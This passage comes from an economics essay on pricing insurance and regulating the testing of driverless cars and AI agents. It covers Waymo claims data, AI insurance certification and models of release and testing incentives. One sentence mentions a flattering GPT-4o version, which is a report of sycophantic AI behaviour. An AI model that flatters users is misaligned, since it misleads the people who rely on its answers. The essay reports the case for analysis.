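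The choice of k also affects the price. In the more rigorous method that Atkinson describes, k = 1/s² when n counts expected claims, where s is the typical fraction by which customers' true rates differ from the average. A k of 135 therefore suits customers whose rates typically differ from the average by about 9%. That might be reasonable for similar groups of human drivers, but a new driving program could be ten times safer than people or twice as dangerous. If the typical difference is 50%, k is 4, and Waymo's own record determines almost the whole price.

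### Swiss Re's study of Waymo's claims

Crashes are only a rough guide to claims, since Waymo's insurer often owes nothing when another driver hits a Waymo car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, therefore worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims. The cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026).

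The study compared these numbers with claims against human drivers in the same areas and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This is evidence against the objection that Waymo's cars do well mainly because they are new.

The reductions imply that human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over the same distance, instead of two. Luck cannot plausibly explain that gap, so the study can show that the cars are safer than people. But two claims are a poor basis for deciding what an insurer should charge, because the expected number over that distance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6.3, with 90% confidence.

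At the study's combined rate of 0.43 claims per million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 2.5 billion miles to produce 1,082 claims. Reported crashes are about twelve times as common as claims, so an insurer could use them as an early signal, much as researchers use injuries in place of deaths. But the insurer would need to know how many crashes occur per claim, and the estimate of twelve is based on only 11 claims.

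In July 2026 NAMIC, an association of US mutual insurers, said its industry still lacked credible loss data. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC wants figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers charge differently for automated miles. NAMIC had earlier complained that the law did not make clear who owns the data cars record or who may see it.

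NAMIC has a point about costs. If a car has 80% fewer claims but each claim costs three times as much, for example because of expensive sensors, the insurer's claim costs fall by only 40%. Its position on claim frequency is weaker, at least for Waymo. Insurers also have a commercial interest in this position, because charging human-driver rates for safer cars is profitable until a competitor offers a discount.

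### Pricing a city where the cars have never driven

Waymo plans to start a commercial service in Germany. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes its partnership with the German insurer Allianz, which includes insurance, claims handling, safety research and vehicle recovery. Allianz will have to set its first price without any claims from driverless taxi rides in Germany.

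Jang proposes a way to set such a price from experience elsewhere. The data are 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four US cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. A credibility formula combines each city's own crash rate with the four-city average. Even with this data, the local rate gets a weight of only 46% in Phoenix and 12% in Austin. Austin had 10.2 reported crashes per million miles, but the formula lowers its rate to 6.1, close to the average of 5.6. If Austin really is more dangerous for the cars, an insurer that follows the formula will charge too little.

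To make forecasts for a new city, Jang's method relies most on data from cities with similar streets, population and crash history. Boston resembles San Francisco, while Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix. The forecast ranges are still wide, with an upper limit about 19 times the lower one for Denver and 250 times for Miami.

The central forecasts, 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, also look much too low, since rates in the four existing cities range from 2.9 to 10.2. The formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version, and the version in about 99% of the crash records multiplies the rate by about six. Including that effect would raise Boston's forecast from 1.2 to about 7, the same as San Francisco's rate.

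More miles in the same four cities would do little to improve the method, because for this purpose each city is a single observation and four is a very small sample. When Jang left out one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the other three, borrowing from similar cities worked no better than treating all cities alike. In simulations, it took about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over a simpler measure of similarity.

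An insurer can soon correct a poor forecast, though. Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would cover a million miles in 17 days. At San Francisco's rate, the fleet would have about seven reported crashes over that distance, so the insurer could start with a high price and a short contract, then revise the price within months.

### Why insurers exclude AI

Software agents are harder to insure. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liability for AI. The podcast Security & GRC Decoded says many insurers are beginning to exclude AI risks from cyber policies, though its source is AIUC, a start-up that sells AI insurance and benefits if other insurers refuse to.

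Shared faults, which can cause losses at many companies at once, are probably a bigger obstacle than scarce data, since insurers often cover new risks with little data. Suppose 1,000 companies use email agents, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and more than $20 million less than once in 500 years. It can charge $12 million in total premiums, keep a reserve and be fairly safe.

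If all 1,000 companies use the same model, and one fault hits them all at once, the average cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It would learn very little from a decade without claims, because there is a 90% chance of such a decade anyway. The insurer can cap its total payout, spread its customers across different models, or exclude AI from its coverage. If it excludes AI, the companies that use the agents bear the loss themselves.

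Frequent small losses would be easier to price, at least while the agent stays the same. If an agent causes one claim per 100,000 tasks and the insurer's customers together run a million tasks a day, the insurer would receive 1,082 claims in 108 days, but the developer may have released a new model by then.

### Policies that depend on a certificate

AIUC insures agents based on tests instead of waiting for claims. A company whose agent meets AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, can buy its insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its practices, then tests the agent for problems such as false statements, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an independent auditor reviews the evidence.

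ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained insurance this way, and its certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If 5,000 independent attacks all failed, the rule of three would suggest a success rate below about 1 in 1,700. Few agents are likely to be that secure at first. About one attack in 29 succeeded in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, and at that rate about 170 of 5,000 attacks would succeed. The tests should therefore be good at finding weaknesses for the company to fix, but the company then needs new attacks to check the fixes.

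An insurer also needs more than an attack's success rate to set a price. Suppose a voice agent takes 100,000 calls a month and one caller in 1,000 is an attacker. If 1 in 1,700 attacks succeeds, the agent would fail about once every 17 months. If attackers heard of a weakness and called a hundred times as often, it would fail about six times a month. The tests don't measure how often people will attack the agent or how much a successful attack will cost, so the insurer still needs claims.

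The company that wants the certificate chooses its auditor and presumably pays for the whole process. The test runs should be cheap. At $1 each, 5,000 runs would cost $5,000, much less than one serious claim.

The certificate also describes the agent as it was during the test. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what an organisation can learn from old records before it changes an agent. If the organisation adds a safety check that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try again, the old records cannot show how the agent will respond to a refusal, because it never received one. Restarting the affected tasks from saved points provided the answer in fewer runs than a full new test. An insurer could require a similar partial retest after each update, instead of accepting an outdated certificate or requiring a complete new one.

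### When insurance rewards testing

AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance can encourage responsible development where regulation is hard to get right and voluntary commitments are weak. This works only if better testing lowers the premium enough to pay for the tests.

Suppose a developer expects to cause $1 million of insurable losses a year, and $200,000 of extra testing would halve them. Without insurance, the developer would save $500,000 a year and should pay for the tests. If it were insured and every developer paid the same premium, testing would save it nothing, and the insurance would only spread the losses among policyholders.

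If the insurer uses the developer's own claims to set the premium, the credibility weight determines how much of the saving the developer receives. With Z at 10%, its premium falls by $50,000 a year once its record reflects the improvement, so the tests take four years to pay for themselves, and the developer may have replaced the agent by then. With Z at 40%, they take one year. Rare harms need the most trials, but they produce few claims and therefore low weights, so pricing by past claims gives developers the least reason to test for them.

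An insurer can strengthen the incentive by making the developer pay part of each loss. If the developer in the example pays 40%, halving the losses saves it $200,000 in the first year, even if the premium never changes. The insurer can also offer a discount for testing, before any claims arrive. Basing the discount on a certificate is a crude way to do this, because a company that has passed gains nothing from testing further unless the price depends on its score.

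The discount is justified only if the tests are sound. Critics point out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, and that auditors compete for repeat business from the companies they assess. An insurer that pays the claims itself has a strong reason to test strictly, but if it passes most of the losses to other insurers and earns a fee on each policy, it has more reason to certify as many agents as it can.

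Even a careful insurer charges only for losses that lead to claims. When an agent submits a false form to a government office and the staff spend an afternoon dealing with it, the office is unlikely to bill the developer. The premium then includes nothing for that harm, so preventing it doesn't lower what the developer pays for insurance.

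## Why developers test less than society would want

A developer has less reason to test when some losses never lead to a claim, and this effect can be large.

### An illustration

In this invented example, a company has an agent with a 90% chance of being harmless. If it is harmful, it does $50,000 of harm to outsiders once per 10,000 uses. Customers will use the agent a million times and pay $1 million, which is what the agent is worth to them. A harmful agent would cause harm about 100 times, for a total of $5 million, so society would be $4 million better off without it.

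The company can buy supervised trials at $10 each, and it decides in advance how many to run. If the agent is about to do harm, the supervisor stops it and the company withdraws the agent permanently.

Before any testing, each trial has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing a harmful agent (0.1 × 1/10,000). Exposure saves society $4 million, so the first trial is worth $40. Later trials are worth less, because earlier ones may already have exposed the fault. After n trials, the next one is worth $40 × e^(−n/10,000), and society should stop when this falls to the $10 that a trial costs:

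n = 10,000 × ln 4 ≈ 13,900

These 13,900 trials cost $139,000 and would catch a harmful agent 75% of the time. Society's expected gain from the agent is $661,000 after paying for the trials, compared with $500,000 if the company releases it untested. The rule of three would require 30,000 trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. Running that many would still be better than not testing, but society's expected gain would be about $81,000 lower than with 13,900.

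Now suppose the developer pays for only a share s of the harm. Withdrawing a harmful agent saves it s × $5 million in damages and costs it $1 million in earnings, so it runs

n = 10,000 × ln(5s − 1)

trials. A developer that pays for 60% of the harm runs about 6,900, half as many as society would want. Below 40% it runs none. If it pays for between 20% and 40%, it would withdraw an agent that it knew was harmful, but it won't pay to find out. Below 20%, it would make money even from an agent that it knew was harmful.

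Competition makes this worse. Suppose each trial also delays the launch enough for rivals to take $5 of the developer's sales.

| Share of the harm the developer pays for | Trials it runs | Trials it runs if delay costs $5 per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13,900 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 11,000 | 6,900 |
| 60% | 6,900 | 2,900 |
| 50% | 4,100 | 0 |
| 40% or less | 0 | 0 |

If the lost customers buy an equally good agent from a rival, society doesn't lose the $5, and the best number of trials for society is still 13,900. If they go without an agent, society loses the $5 too, and the best number falls to 9,800.

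Rarer harms change the result much more. Suppose a harmful agent does damage once per 100,000 uses, but each harm costs $500,000. It still does $5 million of damage over a million uses, but the first trial is now worth only $4 and costs $10. Counting failures is therefore too expensive a way to detect the danger, even for society.

Testing becomes worthwhile again if the price of a trial falls tenfold, to $1. Society would then buy 139,000 trials for the same $139,000 and again catch a harmful agent 75% of the time. Simulating only the dangerous moments has a similar effect, because each dollar buys more evidence.

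A developer will also test more than society would want if it expects to lose more than the harm it causes. If it expected to pay 150% of the harm, for example, it would run 18,700 trials. Bad publicity or a lost permit can push a developer's losses above the harm. Cruise lost its whole taxi business after a crash whose victim reportedly settled for at most $12 million. So the shortfall in testing is likely to be greatest where harm is hard to trace and falls on people who aren't customers.

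### Companies that cannot pay

A developer that is legally liable for all the harm its agent does may still pay for much less, because many victims never claim. Courts can correct for this by awarding more than the victim lost. If only 60% of harm leads to payment, raising every award by two-thirds restores the full incentive to test. In the Florida case against Tesla, the $200 million in punitive damages was more than four times the company's share of the compensation.

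Larger awards have no effect once the company has run out of money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that can't fully pay for the harm they cause. In the example, a company with $3 million, including the agent's earnings, can pay for at most 60% of the $5 million harm. It therefore runs 6,900 trials, and a company with $2 million runs none, even though the law holds both responsible for all of the harm.

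Bystanders have gone uncompensated for accidents before. Taxi and livery accidents in New York City rose by 41% in the 1990s, and many victims, often people on the sidewalk, could not collect the damages courts had awarded them.

Companies can also limit the assets they stand to lose if they are held liable. When the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and cargo owners quickly began looking for ways to reduce their exposure. A software developer could similarly sell a risky agent through a subsidiary with few assets.

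*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two remedies. The first is for a government to require a company to own enough to pay for the harm it might do. In the example, a $5 million requirement would lead the company to run all 13,900 trials. But it would also exclude a start-up with $500,000, even if its agent would probably do more good than harm.

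Compulsory insurance would let the start-up enter the market, but its effect on testing depends on whether the insurer can see how many trials the company runs. If it can, it can cut the premium by $50 for the first trial, because expected claims fall by that much. The company also expects to lose $10 of earnings through withdrawal, so the trial is worth $40 to it, the same as its value to society. If the insurer can't see the trials, it charges the same premium however many the company runs, and the company runs none. The company with $3 million would have run 6,900 trials without insurance, so in this case compulsory insurance reduces testing.

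Stronger liability can also discourage useful products. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study in which patenting of implants fell by 35% after companies faced a possible extension of product liability. The drop suggests that companies respond strongly to the prospect of liability, but it doesn't show how many good implants patients lost, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous.

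### Evidence that rivals can use for free

Suppose ten companies sell agents built on the same model, so if one agent is harmful, they all are. Each agent has the same earnings and possible harm as in the example, and each company is fully liable. A trial by any company provides evidence about all ten agents. The first trial is worth $400 to the group, and the best total for the group is 10,000 × ln 40, or about 36,900 trials. If the companies split the cost equally, each would pay about $36,900, and a harmful model would go undetected only 2.5% of the time.

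Without an agreement, the companies would do much worse. If all the results are public, they stop testing after a total of 13,900 trials, because another trial costs $10 and is worth less than that to the company paying for it. Each company would also like the others to do the testing. If the results are secret, each company runs 13,900 trials of its own and pays $139,000. Together they spend nearly four times as much as they would under the agreement, and each still has a 25% chance of missing the fault.

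A company that shows a new kind of agent is safe may make it easier for rivals to sell similar ones. Waymo's published record, for example, could reassure people about driverless cars from companies that publish much less. Drug companies have less of this problem because exclusive rights temporarily keep others from selling copies.

A government can require developers to report the harms they find in testing. This keeps companies from needlessly repeating each other's tests, but each company can still wait for someone else to pay for the testing.

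Having to report faults can also make companies reluctant to look for them. If reporting a fault cost $1 million in sales of the developer's other products, a fully liable developer would reduce its testing from 13,900 trials to 11,000, and one that pays for 60% of the harm would stop testing. If developers also have to report harms that happen after release, and those reports cost them just as much, they no longer gain by staying ignorant. Reports should also include the number of trials, so that an agent doesn't appear safe just because its developer ran too few trials to find faults.

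### Racing to be first

In the table above, delay cost the developer $5 per trial. In a race, that cost depends on how quickly rivals are moving. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each has an incentive to neglect safety if that helps it finish first.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger of disaster can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Enmity matters because a team that would be almost as happy with a rival's success as with its own has little reason to risk a disaster to win.

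The danger also grows as teams learn more about each other. For example, a team with four weeks of testing left can win by cutting that to two if it knows that a rival will finish in three. If it knows nothing about the rival, the same cut makes its system less safe and may not help it win.

Mandatory reporting helps everyone avoid the faults that developers find, but it could also make developers hurry if it reveals how close others are to a launch. A regulator could collect launch plans in confidence and publish only the safety results.

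The model fits a race in which the first team to finish gains a decisive advantage. A fixed cost of delay describes most markets for agents better, because a company that launches its email agent a month late loses a month's sales and some customers. The racing model is more relevant to developers of the most advanced AI systems, whose employees describe intense pressure not to slow down unless their competitors do.

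### A small release before a large one

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what a regulator should do when nobody knows how harmful a program is and its developer is more optimistic than everyone else. In the first of two periods in their model, the developer releases the program to some or all of the population. In the second, the developer either releases it to everyone or withdraws it.

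Their test is a small release to paying customers, and it harms outsiders in proportion to the number of users. Supervised trials, like those in the example, prevent the harm they reveal. With m users, the chance that the test produces useful information is

(m / K)^a

where K is the number of users that makes this certain and a is between 0 and 1. If K is a million and a is 0.5, a test with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of producing the information. To double that chance, the developer needs 40,000 users, and to be certain it needs all million. The first users therefore contribute the most.

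The best number of test users is

m = K × (a × L × N / K)^(1/(1 − a))

up to a maximum of K. N is the population. L is the expected future gain per person from the information, divided by the net harm of adding one more test user now. If N and K are both a million, a is 0.5 and L is 0.2, the best test has 10,000 users.

In this model, a developer that does test exposes too many people, because it ignores most of the harm to others and so calculates too high a value for L. If it calculates L as 0.6, it tests on 90,000 users, nine times as many as it should.

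Developers also skip tests that society would want. Suppose each user gains $20 from a program but causes an expected $30 of harm, spread over a million people. For society's sake, the developer should not release the program to everyone without learning more. But the developer bears at most as much of that harm as any other person, a tiny fraction of a cent per user, so it releases the program to everyone immediately.

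The formula for information suits common problems better than rare harms. With a at 0.5 and K at a million, ten users have a 0.3% chance of producing useful information, but ten trials have only a 0.001% chance of revealing a harm that happens once in a million uses. Under the formula, the first few users are so informative that some testing is always worthwhile if the program is too risky to release at once. With a one-in-a-million harm, however, even the first trial can cost more than it is worth. Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out the fixed cost of setting up a test, and acknowledge that if they included it, some programs would be neither tested nor released.

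### Why taxing the harm fails

One remedy is to charge the developer for all the harm its program does. This works if the developer and society agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much, so it still tests too little.

In the example, optimism can reduce testing as much as partial liability does. If a fully liable developer thinks its agent has a 5% chance of being harmful, when the true figure is 10%, it runs 6,900 trials. A developer that estimates the chance correctly but pays for only 60% of the harm runs the same number. If the fully liable developer thinks the chance is below 2.5%, it runs no trials.

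The regulator could instead tax developers in advance for the harm it expects. But to get the right amount of testing, it would have to adjust the tax for each developer's beliefs and charge optimists more. Developers would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. If the regulator uses one rate for all developers, the more optimistic ones test on too many people and the less optimistic ones on too few.

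Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a rule with two stages:

1. If the program's expected benefits exceed its expected harm by the regulator's estimate, the developer may release it to everyone. Otherwise, the regulator limits the test to the number of users that is best for society.
2. After the test, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the program. If the test produced no information, the program is still too risky and has to be withdrawn.

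Every developer in the model wants a larger test than the limit allows, so they all choose exactly the limit. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what each developer believes.

A limit on users also restrains companies that can't pay damages in full. Suppose the most a developer can lose is the revenue from its program. In the example, that is $1 million, or 20% of the harm, so the threat of damages would not make it run a single trial.

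The model's main weakness is that its measure of a good outcome depends on the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right to be optimistic, the rule delays or blocks a good product, and this still counts as a success in the model. The regulator also has to know how informative a test of a given size will be, and it may have little idea for a new kind of agent.

Testing every small change would be wasteful too. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024) describes an earlier version of the research, in which regulators could exempt programs that differed little from existing ones. Rebelo compared testing trivial changes to repeating a clinical trial because an aspirin pill had changed colour. Such exemptions are reasonable if someone can tell which changes are trivial, but OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial.

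Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as the kind of restricted release they have in mind, although its main purpose was to get other companies' software fixed. Utah's prescribing pilots are closer to the rule, because the state decides after each stage whether the company may continue.

Harm to customers is a separate problem. If customers know that a program may harm them, they pay less for it, which gives the developer a reason to make it safer. But they may overlook the harm. For example, people who rely on a language model to save effort may not think about how this affects their memory. The developer can then charge full price without making the program safer, which widens the gap between how much it tests and how much society would want it to.

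### Waiting for evidence

Economists disagree about whether society should adopt a risky technology slowly or quickly. The answer depends largely on how people learn about the technology's dangers.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about the risk as time passes, however much they use the technology. In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The reasoning is the same as for a run of safe trials, except that each year counts as a trial.

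A disaster would do damage worth one to five times the output of each sector that uses the technology, and half of those sectors could not switch back to their old technology. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and take about 40 years to reach the rest. If the technology's productivity grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

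Companies that don't pay for all the damage a technology causes adopt it too soon. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but a single tax for all sectors may not, because the sectors that harm others most may suffer little harm themselves. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen can help. Utah did something similar when it allowed an AI system to prescribe acne cream but not isotretinoin.

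The recommendation to wait depends on the assumption that some sectors can't switch back. If every sector could switch back, society should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive than the old one.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology without using it, which is harder to accept for autonomous agents. RotaShield's risk and the flaw in Waymo's blackout procedure both became apparent only in wide use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest this for later research.

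### Learning by using

Gans assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using the technology. The chance of finding out whether it is harmful is 50% if half of people adopt it and 100% if everyone does.

Suppose that full adoption brings $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods, and that a harmful technology does $5 billion of damage in each. A dollar in the second period is worth 90 cents in the first. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm was below 20%. Now suppose that the chance is 30%, but that society learns during the first period whether the technology is harmful and can then abandon it. Full adoption has an expected loss of $0.5 billion in the first period. The 70% chance that the technology proves safe makes the second period worth an expected $0.63 billion. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile, because the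 expected gain in the second period exceeds the expected loss in the first.

The same reasoning can make testing before release unnecessary in the example of the million-use agent. The example has so far assumed that a harmful agent stays in use and causes 100 harms. Suppose instead that someone notices the first harm and the company withdraws the agent at once, which limits the damage to $50,000. Since there is a 10% chance that the agent is harmful, testing it by releasing it has an expected cost of $5,000 in damage, far less than the $139,000 cost of the supervised trials.

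But the developer would have paid the $139,000, while the $50,000 harm falls on an outsider. A regulator that allows a quick release for this reason should at least make sure the outsider is compensated. The argument also fails if nobody notices the harm, as when an agent sends a private file to a stranger.

In Gans's model, society should adopt a technology only partially at first if adoption can't be reversed. With the same benefits and damage and a 15% chance of harm, irreversibility lowers the best initial level of adoption from 100% to about 73%. With a 22% chance of harm, society should begin with about 44% adoption because it can learn from the experience. If it had no way to learn, it should not adopt the technology at all.

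### A limit that moves

A developer may know more than the regulator about how its tests are going. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy with the best worst-case outcome across everything the developer might learn. They recommend a fixed fee and a hard limit on how far the developer may develop the technology.

The limit guards against "weak optimism", in which the developer becomes more confident as long as no disaster happens. Soon it is confident enough to continue, even though the regulator, with the same evidence, would still want to stop.

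This can happen in the example if the agent starts with a 60% chance of being harmful and the developer pays for 40% of the harm. The developer would release the agent once that chance fell to 50%, which takes about 4,100 clean trials. Society would want to wait until it fell to 20%, which takes about 17,900. Between 4,100 and 17,900 trials, each clean trial makes the developer more eager to release an agent that society would still reject.

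Koh and Sanguanmoo would not tax additional development below the limit. The developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, so if bad news persuades the developer to stop, the regulator would want to stop too. A tax on each step could distort the developer's decision. The regulator can raise or lower the limit as it learns more.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend this to a technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology itself, using only what it knows, and makes that the maximum at each date. The developer is free to go more slowly, which it would do if it expected bad news or had already had some. Society is then at least as well off as the regulator had planned.

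Regulators are also more likely to keep to such a limit. Under some policies, a developer could rush ahead or hold back to influence the next rule, or the regulator could lose its reason to enforce the old one. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among policies with the best worst-case guarantee, only their moving limit avoids these problems. The proof covers technologies that can expand in a finite number of steps.

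A regulator could crudely limit how fast a fleet expands by letting it double its total miles after each stage without serious trouble. A better rule would also depend on how serious past failures were and what the regulator had learned from other companies. A regulator without expertise would have little basis for setting either rule.

### When the harm cannot be undone

| Model | How people learn about harm | If release can be reversed | If release cannot be reversed |
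|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a limited release | Test risky programs on a few users, then decide | Allow only programs that already look worthwhile |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | As time passes | Adopt as soon as the technology is more productive | Adopt slowly, starting where damage would be smallest |
| Gans | From use | Adopt widely, unless harm is too likely | Start with part of the economy, unless harm is very unlikely or too likely |
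| Koh and Sanguanmoo | From use and as time passes | Not covered | Raise the limit as evidence comes in |

Testing can be useful even when a release is irreversible. A test on 10,000 people may permanently harm some of them and still show whether to expose the other 990,000. Gans's model captures this, so it is the better guide here. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend no tests for an irreversible release, but the way they represent irreversibility seems too crude. They give the second period no weight, so information that arrives then has no value.

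All four models are about whether people can stop using the technology, which is different from whether they can repair the damage. A developer can switch off an agent that runs on the developer's computers, but this does not bring back someone the agent has killed. A developer that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't withdraw it, even after a minor fault. Gans's case for early release is reasonable if the developer can switch off the agent and the first harm is small, but it is much weaker for a model that anyone can copy.

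It also fails when a single harm is enormous. Suppose a harmful agent causes an average of one $5 million disaster per million uses. By the time a disaster reveals the fault, most of the damage the agent was likely to do has already happened. Supervised trials don't help, because the first one costs $10 and is worth only 40 cents.

A regulator could limit the agent to 10,000 uses. A harmful agent would then have a 1% chance of causing the disaster, so if the agent has a 10% chance of being harmful, the expected damage falls to about $5,000. But 10,000 uses without a disaster would lower the chance that the agent is harmful only from 10% to 9.9%, so that record alone would not justify raising the limit.

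The limit gives engineers time to study the agent's design, build a backup that stops it, or reduce the damage that a disaster would do. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for such progress in an extension of their model. But a developer that expects others to bear most of the harm from a disaster has little reason to pay for this work. If nobody does, the regulator will face the same decision a year later with almost no new evidence.
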